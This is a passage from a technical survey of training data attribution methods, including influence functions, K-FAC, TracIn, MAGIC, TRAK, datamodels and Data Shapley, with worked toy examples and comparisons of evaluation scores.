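One of their methods for finding that vector starts from $g = \nabla L(z_q,\hat\theta)$ and repeats the update $v \leftarrow g + (I - H)v$. With a single parameter, a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 0.5, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the correct answer of 2. Each round needs only the product of the Hessian and a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient and can be estimated from one randomly chosen training example instead of the full dataset. On the digits, ten repeats of 5,000 rounds gave accurate scores without using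 all 55,000 training examples.

This has to start again for each new query. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) instead builds a compact approximation of the curvature that serves all queries. In a linear layer with inputs $a$, let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the layer's weights is then the product $\delta a^\top$. K-FAC averages $aa^\top$ into a matrix $A$ and $\delta\delta^\top$ into a matrix $S$, and approximates the layer's curvature by their Kronecker product:

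$$H_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad (A \otimes S)^{-1} = A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two tables with a million entries each replace one with a trillion entries. This requires assuming that a layer's inputs and its output gradients vary independently, and that different layers do not interact.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which takes another pass over the training data. This is more accurate in theory, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) found no clear improvement in attribution and used K-FAC for its main comparison, though it applied both methods to compressed gradients.

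Both methods usually start from the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and drops the curvature of the network itself. This matrix never has negative curvature, so it is stable to invert. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) cautions that the dropped part may contain information that influence functions need. In networks built from piecewise-linear units, that part can be non-zero only between layers, and K-FAC ignores interactions between layers anyway, so it loses nothing more by using Gauss-Newton.

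### Models that are not at a minimum

The derivation assumed that training had reached a unique minimum. The toy sheep classifier has no such minimum, because lowering the wool parameter and raising the red-square parameter always improves the fit to its two photographs. Putting its actual parameters into the formula anyway gives a score of 0 for the training sheep and −1.00 for the cow, whereas retraining gave +0.218 for the sheep and −0.282 for the cow.

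The formula gives zero because it assumes a model that fits its data as well as it can. Such a model would fit the sheep photograph using only the red square parameter, so removing that photograph would leave the wool parameter unchanged. The real model took one training step on each photograph, and its step on the sheep changed the wool and red square parameters equally.

In large networks, training usually stops early, many parameter settings fit the data equally well, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The usual remedy for these problems is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$ for some small positive $\lambda$. Koh and Liang tried this on a small image network that had not converged after 500,000 steps, and the predicted and actual changes in loss still had a correlation of 0.86. They also found that the estimates were far too large for a loss with a kink,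 where the second derivative doesn't exist, until they smoothed the loss.

Later results were much worse. According to Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Basu and colleagues argued in 2020 that influence functions in deep networks are "fragile": their accuracy depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the strength of the penalty on its parameters, the method of inverting the Hessian and the choice of query. Bae and colleagues split the disagreement with retraining into five parts:

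1. Retraining normally starts from the original random parameters, while the formula describes a small move away from the finished model.
2. Damping holds the parameters near their current values.
3. If training stopped early, further training changes the model even when no example is missing.
4. The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
5. Software inverts the Hessian only approximately.

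On every task they tried, from regression to a small language model, the first three parts accounted for most of the disagreement. Those three are differences in the question, while the last two are errors in the answer. Bae and colleagues therefore defined the question that the damped formula does answer, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF):

$$\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n D_j\bigl(f_\theta(x_j), f_{\hat\theta}(x_j)\bigr) - \frac{1}{n}L(z_i,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \hat\theta\|^2$$

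The first term penalises changes to the model's current predictions on the training data. For squared error, $D_j$ is half the squared difference between the old and new predictions. The second term raises the loss on the example to be removed, and the third keeps the parameters close to their current values. In effect, the PBRF is the result of making the existing model forget one example while changing it as little as possible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the damped Gauss-Newton formula gives the exact influence for this quantity.

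Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the estimated change in test loss with three kinds of actual change. These are the correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits:

| Network | Retraining from the start | Further training from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
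| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With so few deletions, the individual figures in the first two columns are unreliable. The perceptron's correlation of −0.55 becomes 0.01 when ranks are used instead of values, so a few points must account for the negative figure. Still, nothing in those columns suggests that the scores predict the results of retraining. Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 is compatible with this, because they continued training from the finished model and tested only the 100 examples with the largest scores, whose effects are large enough to distinguish from the noise.

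The ridge example shows the opposite pattern. If the damping equals the penalty, its PBRF gives the same result as retraining, and all the error comes from the straight-line approximation in the fourth part.

How reassuring this is depends on the purpose. Bae and colleagues show that the PBRF can replace retraining for finding mislabelled examples, and someone debugging a particular model may well want to know what that model would forget. But the first column is the relevant one for someone who needs to know whether a model trained without a certain photographer's pictures would still make the same prediction, because that is a question about retraining. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) judges that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

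### Gradient products, TracIn and representer points

Several methods don't use the Hessian. A training step of size $\eta$ on example $z_i$ changes the query's loss by about $-\eta\,\nabla L(z_q,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$. The dot product of the two gradients therefore measures how much one more step on $z_i$ would reduce the query's loss. It equals the influence function with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix, apart from the factor $1/n$.

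In the ridge example, the query's gradient is $(0, -1.5)$, so the mislabelled example scores −0.75. The influence function gives −0.375, and the true change in the query's loss is −0.625. A constant factor would not affect the ranking, but curvature differs between directions, so ignoring it can. This is why plain similarity wrongly counted some training 7s as helpful in Koh and Liang's test. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian no training 7 can count as harmful to a test 7.

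TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up these dot products over the course of training. The practical version uses a set of saved checkpoints $\theta_t$ with learning rates $\eta_t$:

$$\text{TracIn}(z_i,z_q) = \sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L(z_q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t)$$

For the toy sheep classifier, taking the dot product at each step is enough. The training sheep scores +0.25 and the cow −0.24, much closer to the retraining values of +0.22 and −0.28 than the influence function's scores of 0 and −1.00 are. TracIn doesn't require the model to be at a minimum or any matrix to be inverted. But it only adds up the immediate effect of each step, so it leaves out how early steps change later ones.

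Representer methods divide up the prediction itself. In the form that Bacha and George give for ridge regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

$$w \cdot x_q = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i, \qquad \alpha_i = x_q^\top H^{-1}x_i$$

For the query at $(0, 1)$, the mislabelled example has $\alpha = 1/2$ and contributes the entire −0.5. For a query at $(1, 0)$, each of the two identical examples contributes 1/3. Removing one of them lowers the prediction by only 1/6, because the other's contribution rises to 1/2. Representer scores therefore divide a prediction among training examples, as Shapley values divide it among features, but do not predict the effect of removing an example. In deep networks they generally apply only to a linear last layer, with all earlier layers fixed, so they do not capture an example's effect on the features that layer uses.

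The influence formula is symmetric in the query and the training example, so one can adjust the model on the query and measure how the loss on each training example changes. Berdoz and colleagues apply this to generated text by training one copy of the model towards the text and another away from it. They then rank training examples by the absolute difference between their losses under the two copies. This method needs no gradients for the training examples, but the ranking does not separate helpful examples from harmful ones because it ignores the sign of the difference.

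### Why outliers top many lists

The same few odd examples often appear near the top of the lists for many unrelated queries. For a logistic classifier, the training gradient is the example's features multiplied by the model's error on it. Suppose two training photographs have identical features, but one is labelled correctly and the other is mislabelled. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, its error is 0.01 on the first photograph and 0.99 on the second, so the mislabelled photograph's score is 99 times as large in magnitude for every query.

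This is partly correct, since badly fitted examples do change the parameters more, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what is special about one query. Gradient cosine similarity divides each gradient by its length, so the two photographs get scores of the same size with opposite signs. Sindlinger and colleagues scale their gradients in the same way to stop outliers from dominating.

RelatIF, a method from 2020, applies the idea to influence functions. It divides each score by the root of the example's influence on itself:

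$$\frac{\nabla L(z_q)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)}{\sqrt{\nabla L(z_i)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)}}$$

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, show that with a single output, the result of normalising is independent of the training label. They offer this as the reason RelatIF picks fewer outliers and mislabelled examples. It also makes normalising a poor choice for finding labelling errors, because it discards the label information that would reveal them.

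Bacha and George chose gradient cosine for their work on sheep and cows partly because it takes little compute and had done best in an earlier comparison of explanation methods. Two of the three tests in that comparison check whether the top training example belongs to the same class or subclass as the query. These tests favour lists of examples that look sensible to people, and would penalise a method that correctly reported a dog as helpful for recognising a fish.

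### Differentiating through training

Another group of methods, called unrolling, follows the training run itself. The link with influence functions is clearest in a formula from Ma and Nyarko. Suppose one reweights an example in a trained model and continues with $T$ steps of gradient descent of size $\eta$. The inverse Hessian in the influence function then becomes

$$H^{-1}\bigl(I - (I - \eta H)^T\bigr)$$

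With $\eta = 0.1$ and $T = 100$, a direction with curvature 1 gets a factor of almost exactly 1, the same as with the inverse Hessian. A direction with curvature 0.001 gets a factor of about 10, where the inverse Hessian would give 1,000, because training has not gone on long enough to move that far. In very flat directions the factor is about $\eta T$ whatever the curvature, so the result resembles a plain gradient dot product. Damping with $\lambda = 0.1$ gives similar factors of 0.91 and 9.9, so it roughly accounts for training that stopped early.

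Full unrolling tracks how each update affected all the later ones. In the toy classifier, the step on the sheep raised the wool parameter by 0.5. That made the model more confident that the woolly cow was a sheep, so the cow's corrective step was about 0.12 larger. The sheep's net effect on the parameter was therefore 0.38, which matches the difference found by retraining without the sheep. TracIn counts the sheep's own step but not its effect on the cow's step.

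Exact unrolling is difficult because it requires storing the parameters from every training step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature within each as stationary. Each segment then has a formula like the influence function's, which SOURCE computes with EK-FAC. Six checkpoints were enough in the experiments. Unlike an influence function, SOURCE can account for the optimiser and for when an example appeared, so it also suits models trained on one dataset and then another. Bae and colleagues report that it predicted the effects of removing groups of examples better than earlier methods, especially for models that had not converged or had trained in stages.

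*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the approximation by computing the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to each training example's weight. The method starts from the query's gradient at the end of training and works backwards through every update, adding up how a change in each example's weight would have altered the result. It reconstructs earlier training states from a small number of saved ones instead of storing them all. The full calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

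A derivative still gives only a straight-line estimate of the effect of removing an example. For the toy classifier, it gives scores of +0.20 for the sheep and −0.33 for the cow, while retraining gives +0.22 and −0.28. They differ because removing one of two examples is a large change. MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in the weights must have a predictable effect, and many standard training routines are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training normally for a few hundred steps first and using the result as the starting point, but the method then cannot account for the data used in those steps.

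### The leading methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly compare methods by the linear datamodeling score, which is 1 for a perfect method. To compute it, they remove random groups of training examples, retrain the model, and take the rank correlation between the results the method predicted for a query and the actual results.

MAGIC is well ahead by this measure. Ilyas and Engstrom report that it scores 0.96 when a random 1% of CIFAR-10 is removed, against about 0.25 for the best existing methods. Their baselines were TRAK, which uses compressed gradients, and EK-FAC. On a language model with 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the baselines did no better than guessing. The comparison favours MAGIC somewhat, because it predicts changes to one particular run with the random seed fixed, while the baselines estimate the average change over seeds. Still, it is hard to attribute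 such a large gap to this difference alone.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with MAGIC, which scored 0.91 on CIFAR-10 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. It scored above 0.99 in both cases for a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to select demonstrations for imitation learning, in which a model learns to act by copying examples.

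MAGIC's main drawback is that every query needs its own backward run. In Ilyas and Engstrom's test on CIFAR-10, EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC for one query, but their running time hardly grew with more queries. MAGIC would therefore lose its speed advantage by about a hundred queries.

Chen and colleagues use fewer backward runs by combining several queries in each one. Because differentiation is linear, a run on the sum of two queries' gradients returns the sum of their scores, and a moderate number of well-chosen combinations can approximate every query's list of scores. For 500 queries on CIFAR-10, their method SPELL had a datamodeling score of 0.34 with 50 runs and 0.45 with 100, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for random combinations. A related method, MAGE, reproduced the full table of scores with a relative error of 0.16 after 100 runs, but its datamodeling score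 was only 0.34. The two measures differ because a few queries with very large influence scores dominate the error, while the datamodeling score counts every query equally. Chen and colleagues did not compare SPELL with EK-FAC or TRAK, so it is unclear how far it improves on them.

| Method | What it computes | What it needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Actual change after removal | One training run per example | Seed noise is smaller than the effect |
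| Influence function | Effect of a small reweighting at the minimum | Final model and inverse Hessian | Training reached a unique minimum |
| K-FAC, EK-FAC | The same, with approximate curvature | Final model and two small matrices per layer | Layers do not interact |
| Gradient dot product or cosine | Effect of one more training step | Final model | Curvature does not matter |
| TracIn | Sum of immediate effects during training | Several checkpoints | Steps do not affect later steps |
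| Representer points | Share of the prediction | Final model's last layer | Lower layers are fixed |
| SOURCE | Approximate effect through the whole run | About six checkpoints | Gradients and curvature are stable within segments |
| MAGIC | Exact derivative through the whole run | A replay of training for each query | Training is smooth |

As of late 2026, MAGIC is the best choice for tracing a handful of predictions by a model that is practical to retrain several times. Replaying the training of a large language model is much less practical. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used the damped Gauss-Newton formula for such models. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC with gradient similarity and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients. They left out MAGIC and SOURCE because neither scales well to many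 queries.

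## Measuring the effect of groups of examples by retraining

People who trace a prediction often care about a group of training examples, such as every sheep photograph with a red square or every picture by one photographer. They usually score a group by adding up the scores of its members. *Bergson* (2026), which presents an open-source attribution library, explains that this assumes removing a group has roughly the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each example alone. That assumption often fails, and the most reliable way to check it is to retrain the model without the whole group.

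### Why single scores do not add up

Suppose the ridge regression from the previous section, with a penalty of 1, has two identical training examples with features $(0, 1)$ and the label −1. Its prediction at $(0, 1)$ is 0 with neither copy, −1/2 with one and −2/3 with both. Removing one copy changes the prediction by 1/6, but removing both changes it by 2/3, twice the sum of the changes from removing each copy alone.

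The error goes the other way when starting with no data. Adding one copy moves the prediction by −1/2, so summing the effects of two copies gives −1, but the true prediction with both is −2/3. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this double counting of near-duplicates and adds a term to influence functions to account for the overlap. Across six dataset-model pairs, the corrected scores predicted the results of removing groups and retraining substantially better than earlier influence methods.

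Examples can also depend on each other. Suppose a model can answer a question only if it has learned two facts, each from a different document. Removing either document makes the model unable to answer, so adding up the effects of the two separate removals counts that loss twice. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) built a test around such dependence, using questions that require the model to combine three relations from different parts of the training data.

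### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou proposed dividing the credit for a model's performance among its training examples in the way that SHAP divides an output among features. If $V(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on the set $S$, the Data Shapley value of example $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

This is the average change from adding the example to a random set of the other examples, with every set size weighted equally. In the ridge example, using the prediction instead of performance, a copy contributes −1/2 if it is added first and −1/6 if it is added second. Each copy's value is therefore −1/3, and the two values add up to the full −2/3.

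Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula with three fairness conditions. An example that never changes the performance gets zero, two examples that always contribute equally get the same value, and an example's values for separate test points add up to its value for all of them together. These conditions determine the values up to a constant factor. Setting that factor to $1/n$ makes the values of all examples sum to the difference in performance between training on the full dataset and training on no data.

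An example's Shapley value can differ from the effect of removing it, though. In the ridge example, removing one copy changes the prediction by half the copy's Shapley value. Copies can also get the same Shapley values as examples that only work together. Two documents get 1/2 each whether either one is enough to teach the model a fact or both are required. That may be fine for paying the documents' owners, but someone who wants to delete a document needs to know which case applies.

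An exact calculation requires a training run for each of the $2^n$ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by adding the examples one at a time in a random order and retraining after each addition. Once performance is close to that of a model trained on the full dataset, they stop and assign the remaining examples a value of zero for that round. They average the results over many random orders. One round can take up to $n$ training runs, which is feasible for a logistic regression on 1,000 patients but not for a large network.

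In three tests with mislabelled data, checking examples from the lowest value upwards found the wrong labels sooner than checking them in order of leave-one-out effect. For two of the three models, the leave-one-out order was about as good as a random one. Ghorbani and Zou also valued the data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and the value of Nottingham's data was clearly negative. They suggest this is because age, the strongest predictor overall, did not differ significantly between healthy and diagnosed patients there. That is plausible, but a single centre may also have too few patients to show such a difference.

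### Datamodels

A datamodel predicts what a model would output for one query if someone trained it on a given part of the training set. *Datamodels* describes how to build one:

1. Draw many random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, for example half of the examples each time.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output $f(S_j)$ for the query. For classifiers, this is the logit of the correct label minus the highest logit among the other labels.
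3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from a list of ones and zeros, $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$, showing which examples were in the subset:

$$\min_w \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \bigl(w \cdot \mathbf{1}_{S_j} - f(S_j)\bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of example $i$. The penalty sets most weights to zero, since a prediction probably depends on only a small part of the data. The formula can also include a constant.

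A linear formula captures only part of the effect of the two copies in the ridge regression. Fitted to all four subsets without the penalty on its weights, the formula has a weight of −1/3 for each copy and a constant of −1/12.

| Training examples present | Actual prediction | Datamodel's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither copy | 0 | −1/12 |
| One copy | −1/2 | −5/12 |
| Both copies | −2/3 | −3/4 |

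The datamodel correctly predicts that removing both copies has an effect of 2/3, but it predicts an effect of 1/3 for removing one copy, when the actual effect is 1/6.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. Each took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so training them all took about a week on a machine with eight. The same networks can be used for every query, because only the recorded output and the fitted weights change. On new random subsets, predictions from the fitted weights had a correlation above 0.99 with the average outputs of networks trained on those subsets.

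The weights also worked for deliberately chosen removals. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, or 0.4% of the data, was enough to make retrained networks misclassify the image. Changing the labels of chosen images, rather than removing them, required only 35. Many predictions therefore depend on a small group of training images that can be found with the right scores, though few depend on a single image.

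Adding terms for combinations of examples would fix the remaining error. In the ridge example, the formula $-\frac{1}{2}z_1 - \frac{1}{2}z_2 + \frac{1}{3}z_1z_2$ is exact, where $z_i$ is 1 if copy $i$ is present. But $d$ examples have $2^d$ possible combinations. Heidari and colleagues keep the number manageable by writing the prediction as a sum of $R$ products:

$$\hat{v}(z) = \sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{j=1}^{d}(a_{rj} + b_{rj}z_j)$$

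This has only $2dR$ parameters but can describe combinations of any size. For instance, a single product, $z_1z_2z_3z_4$, describes a question that needs four documents.

On their test with combined relations, which they designed to contain strong interactions, a variant of this formula reduced the prediction error by 89% compared with a linear datamodel. The gain was smaller when they fine-tuned a model on facts, where the share of variance explained on new subsets rose from 0.579 to 0.668. The first task also had only 24 groups of training examples, so these results support modelling interactions between whole data sources more than between thousands of individual photographs.

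### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, set out to approximate datamodels with far fewer training runs. TRAK replaces the network with a logistic regression, for which a good formula for removing an example already exists. It has five steps:

1. Take the output $f = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, and approximate it as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose features are the gradients of $f$.
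2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which compresses millions of numbers into a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. Call the compressed gradient of training example $i$ $\phi_i$ and that of the query $\phi_q$.
3. Score each training example with the formula below, where the rows of $\Phi$ are the compressed gradients of all training examples:

$$\tau_i = \phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1 - p_i)$$

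4. Repeat this for several networks, each trained on a different random subset, and average the results.
5. Set scores below a threshold to zero and move the others towards zero by the same amount.

The formula closely resembles an influence function. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ takes the place of the curvature, and $1 - p_i$ measures how badly the network fits the training example. Park and colleagues left out the correction for leverage because it made little difference in their tests.

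Training on random subsets in step 4 helps when the training data contains duplicates. If a subset contains only one of two identical photographs, that photograph gets the credit that the two would otherwise share.

TRAK usually needs between a few and 100 networks, and Park and colleagues report that it matched datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. The scores for individual examples agreed less well. With 100 networks, TRAK's scores for CIFAR-10 had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the datamodel weights, compared with 0.00 for TracIn and 0.03 for ordinary influence functions. Two methods can evidently give similar predictions for large random subsets while giving different scores to many of the photographs in them.

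### Removing the top-ranked examples

The simplest test of a trace is to remove the top-ranked training examples, retrain the model and see whether the prediction changes. The result should be compared with that of removing the same number of examples at random, because losing any data can hurt a model. Removing the examples most similar to the input is a stronger baseline, and it shows whether the method does better than similarity alone.

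Park and colleagues ran this test on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed up to 400 training examples, less than 0.5% of the data, and averaged the results over ten training runs. Removing the examples selected with TRAK reduced the model's similarity score for the image and its caption by 0.36. Removing the nearest neighbours reduced it by 0.11, and removing the examples selected with TracIn had no significant effect. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of test to language models fine-tuned on harmful data.

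For classifiers, the removed examples should also have the same label as the query. Removing enough sheep from the training set makes any sheep harder to recognise, so a method that simply lists sheep for every sheep query will cause some errors. Tailor and colleagues therefore let each method choose only from training examples with the query's label. They removed the chosen examples, retrained from scratch and counted how many previously correct answers became wrong. On CIFAR-10, TRAK did nearly as well as their own methods.

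The same study shows that success on one test may predict little about success on another. Tailor and colleagues planted a small black-and-white pattern in 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, 50 from each class, and gave those images a wrong label. The network learned to give the wrong label to any image with the pattern. For a test image with the pattern, TRAK's top 50 contained 0.9% of the responsible training images, no better than chance, while a simple comparison of the network's internal representations found 98.5%.

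Part of the explanation may be that the planted images are redundant. Removing any one of 50 images that teach the same pattern would change very little, so a method that estimates the effect of single removals could correctly rank them low and still be useless for finding the cause.

Adding up scores can also produce poor training sets. Tailor and colleagues selected the 500 images with the highest average scores over many queries. When they used TRAK scores, a network trained on the selected images reached 15.7% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for 500 random images. Much of the gap came from unbalanced classes, and it shrank when they selected the same number of images from each class.

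### The linear datamodeling score

Removing the examples at the top of a ranking doesn't test the scores of the rest. The linear datamodeling score, on which MAGIC came out ahead in the previous section, tests all the scores together. Park and colleagues, who introduced it, add up the scores of the examples in a subset and use the sum as the attribution method's prediction for a model trained on that subset.

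Suppose a method gives four training examples the scores A = 0.5, B = 0.4, C = 0.3 and D = −0.1, and A and B are near-copies. We train a separate model on each of four subsets and record each model's output for the query.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual output | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.7 | 3 | 0.7 | 2 |
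| C and D | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to $4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6$. For $m$ subsets, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{36}{60} = 0.4$$

The method predicted three of the four outputs perfectly, but overrating the pair of near-copies cost it more than half of the possible score.

Park and colleagues trained five networks on each of 100 subsets, each containing half of the training data, and averaged the five networks' outputs. They then averaged the correlations over 2,000 queries. Computing the score this way takes 500 training runs, so researchers mostly use it on small models. On CIFAR-10, TRAK scored 0.355 with 100 separately trained networks and 0.329 with 100 checkpoints saved from only five training runs.

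The score compares only ranks, so a method that halves every effect can still get a perfect score. Random subsets also differ from the groups people usually ask about, such as all the pictures by one photographer. A random half of the data will nearly always contain some of those pictures, so a high score is weak evidence about the effect of removing them all.

### Checks that need no retraining

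*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed some checks that take less computation. One adapts the randomisation test for heat maps by comparing the trained network's ranking of training examples with that of a network with random weights. Similarity between raw pixels necessarily fails because it doesn't involve the network. Similarity across all the network's layers also fails. In the last hidden layer, distance and cosine similarity pass, but the plain dot product fails. Every gradient method the paper tested passes.

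Another test is whether the top training example has the label that the model predicted. It did 99.6% of the time on average with cosine similarity between gradients, and 37.2% with influence functions. In a stricter version, the original classes are randomly merged into two and a network is trained on the merged labels. The top example then has to come from the query's original class, which it did 75.3% of the time with gradient cosine and 30.9% with influence functions.

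Hanawa and colleagues call these minimal requirements for an explanation that people will accept. For a method meant to find causes, failing the randomisation test is clearly a fault, but failing the others is not necessarily one, because an influential example need not share the query's label. For instance, images of dogs helped a network recognise a fish.

### Randomness in training

Every test that involves retraining compares a method's predictions with a moving target, because two runs on the same data give different models. Averaging several runs for each subset reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how much it lowers the measured correlation:

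$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

Here $R$ is the number of runs per subset, and $\lambda$ is the output's variance between runs on the same subset divided by its variance between subsets. The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaved almost identically in their tests. Setting the true correlation to 1 gives the highest score a perfect method could get.

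| Task | $\lambda$ | Highest possible score, one run per subset | Highest possible score, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Matching questions with answers (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Predicting text (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A score of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 is therefore better than it looks, and scores from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable. Within the same test, every method's score is reduced by the same proportion, so their ranking should stay the same. MAGIC's score of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 is consistent with the limit because its test kept the random seed fixed.

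Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. The correction reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer training runs. They also corrected a bias that comes from using few subsets. With this second correction, 32 subsets gave results as accurate as 96 did without it.

Noise between runs is a bigger problem when the change to the data is small. If removing one example shifts the average output by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, the shift is twice its standard error only after about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. *RL-IF* (2026) therefore removes 4,096 training samples at a time in its reinforcement learning experiments and retrains 32 times for each set.

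*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a training run as one random draw from the distribution of models that the data could produce, and redefines an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. One can measure this change by comparing the average output or its variance, or by computing a distance between the two distributions.

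These measures can pick out different examples. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary far more between retraining runs. A method that measures only the change in the average prediction would miss the second point's role in keeping predictions consistent.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also use this view to defend influence functions, arguing that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", since even a method that predicts the distribution well should correlate weakly with single retraining runs. This noise probably explains some of the poor results in the previous section, but it can't explain all of them, because Bae and colleagues found that influence functions also estimate something different from the effect of retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' evidence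 comes from small networks and datasets.

Whether the distribution is the right target depends on the purpose. In the toy sheep classifier, training on the sheep and then the cow gave the sheep a score of +0.218 and the cow −0.282, so the cow mattered more. Averaged over both orders, the scores are +0.279 and −0.221, so the sheep matters more. The averages are better for deciding what data to collect for the next model, but the scores from the existing model's own training run are better for explaining why it got a photograph wrong.

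### Agreement between methods

When retraining takes too much compute, people may trust a result just because several methods agree on it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, from November 2026, compares 12 methods on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five tasks. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, and shared words.

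Full rankings of the training documents agreed moderately between methods in the same family and very little between methods in different families. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher; guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only within families. Between families, it passed 0.65 only for methods based on shared words and on text embeddings.

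Even the agreement within families may be weaker than it looks. Influence functions and plain gradient products predicted each other's selections well, but their full rankings had almost no correlation. The prediction test fits a separate weight for each query, and that weight can be negative, so a list in exactly reverse order would count as a perfect match. If this happened for some queries, the two methods disagreed about which documents helped and which did harm.

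The comparison involved no retraining, so it can't show which family of methods is right. Methods that count shared words don't try to estimate the effect of training, so there is no reason to expect them to match those that do. But given these results, we can't assume that a word search, which takes little compute, will produce much the same list as a compute-heavy gradient method.

Scores can also mislead because someone has deliberately manipulated them. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) showed that when several organisations train a model together, one of them can inflate its own measured contribution and alter those of the others without making the model less accurate.

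## Finding the influential parts of a training example

People reading a ranked list of training examples still have to work out what matters in each one. This is easy when every photograph at the top has a red square in the corner, but much harder when the examples are long documents. Training feature attribution calculates which parts matter. Feature attribution methods explain a number that a model computes from an input. An influence score is also a number, and it depends on the pixels or words of the training example, so the same methods can divide the score among them.

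### Dividing an influence score among features

Koh and Liang took this step in 2017 by asking how the loss on a query would change if someone slightly altered a training image and retrained. The answer is the derivative of the influence score with respect to the training example's features:

$$\nabla_{x_i} I(z_i, z_q) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

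The last factor is how fast the training example's gradient changes with each feature. A positive entry means raising the feature would lower the query's loss. Koh and Liang used the derivative mainly for attacks that make tiny changes to training images so that a model misclassifies a chosen test image. They also remarked that the derivative can help identify the features most responsible for a prediction, although Bacha and George write that its potential for explanation went unrecognised at the time.

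In ridge regression, the division can be exact. Bacha and George start from the representer formula, which splits a prediction among the training examples, and split each share again by feature:

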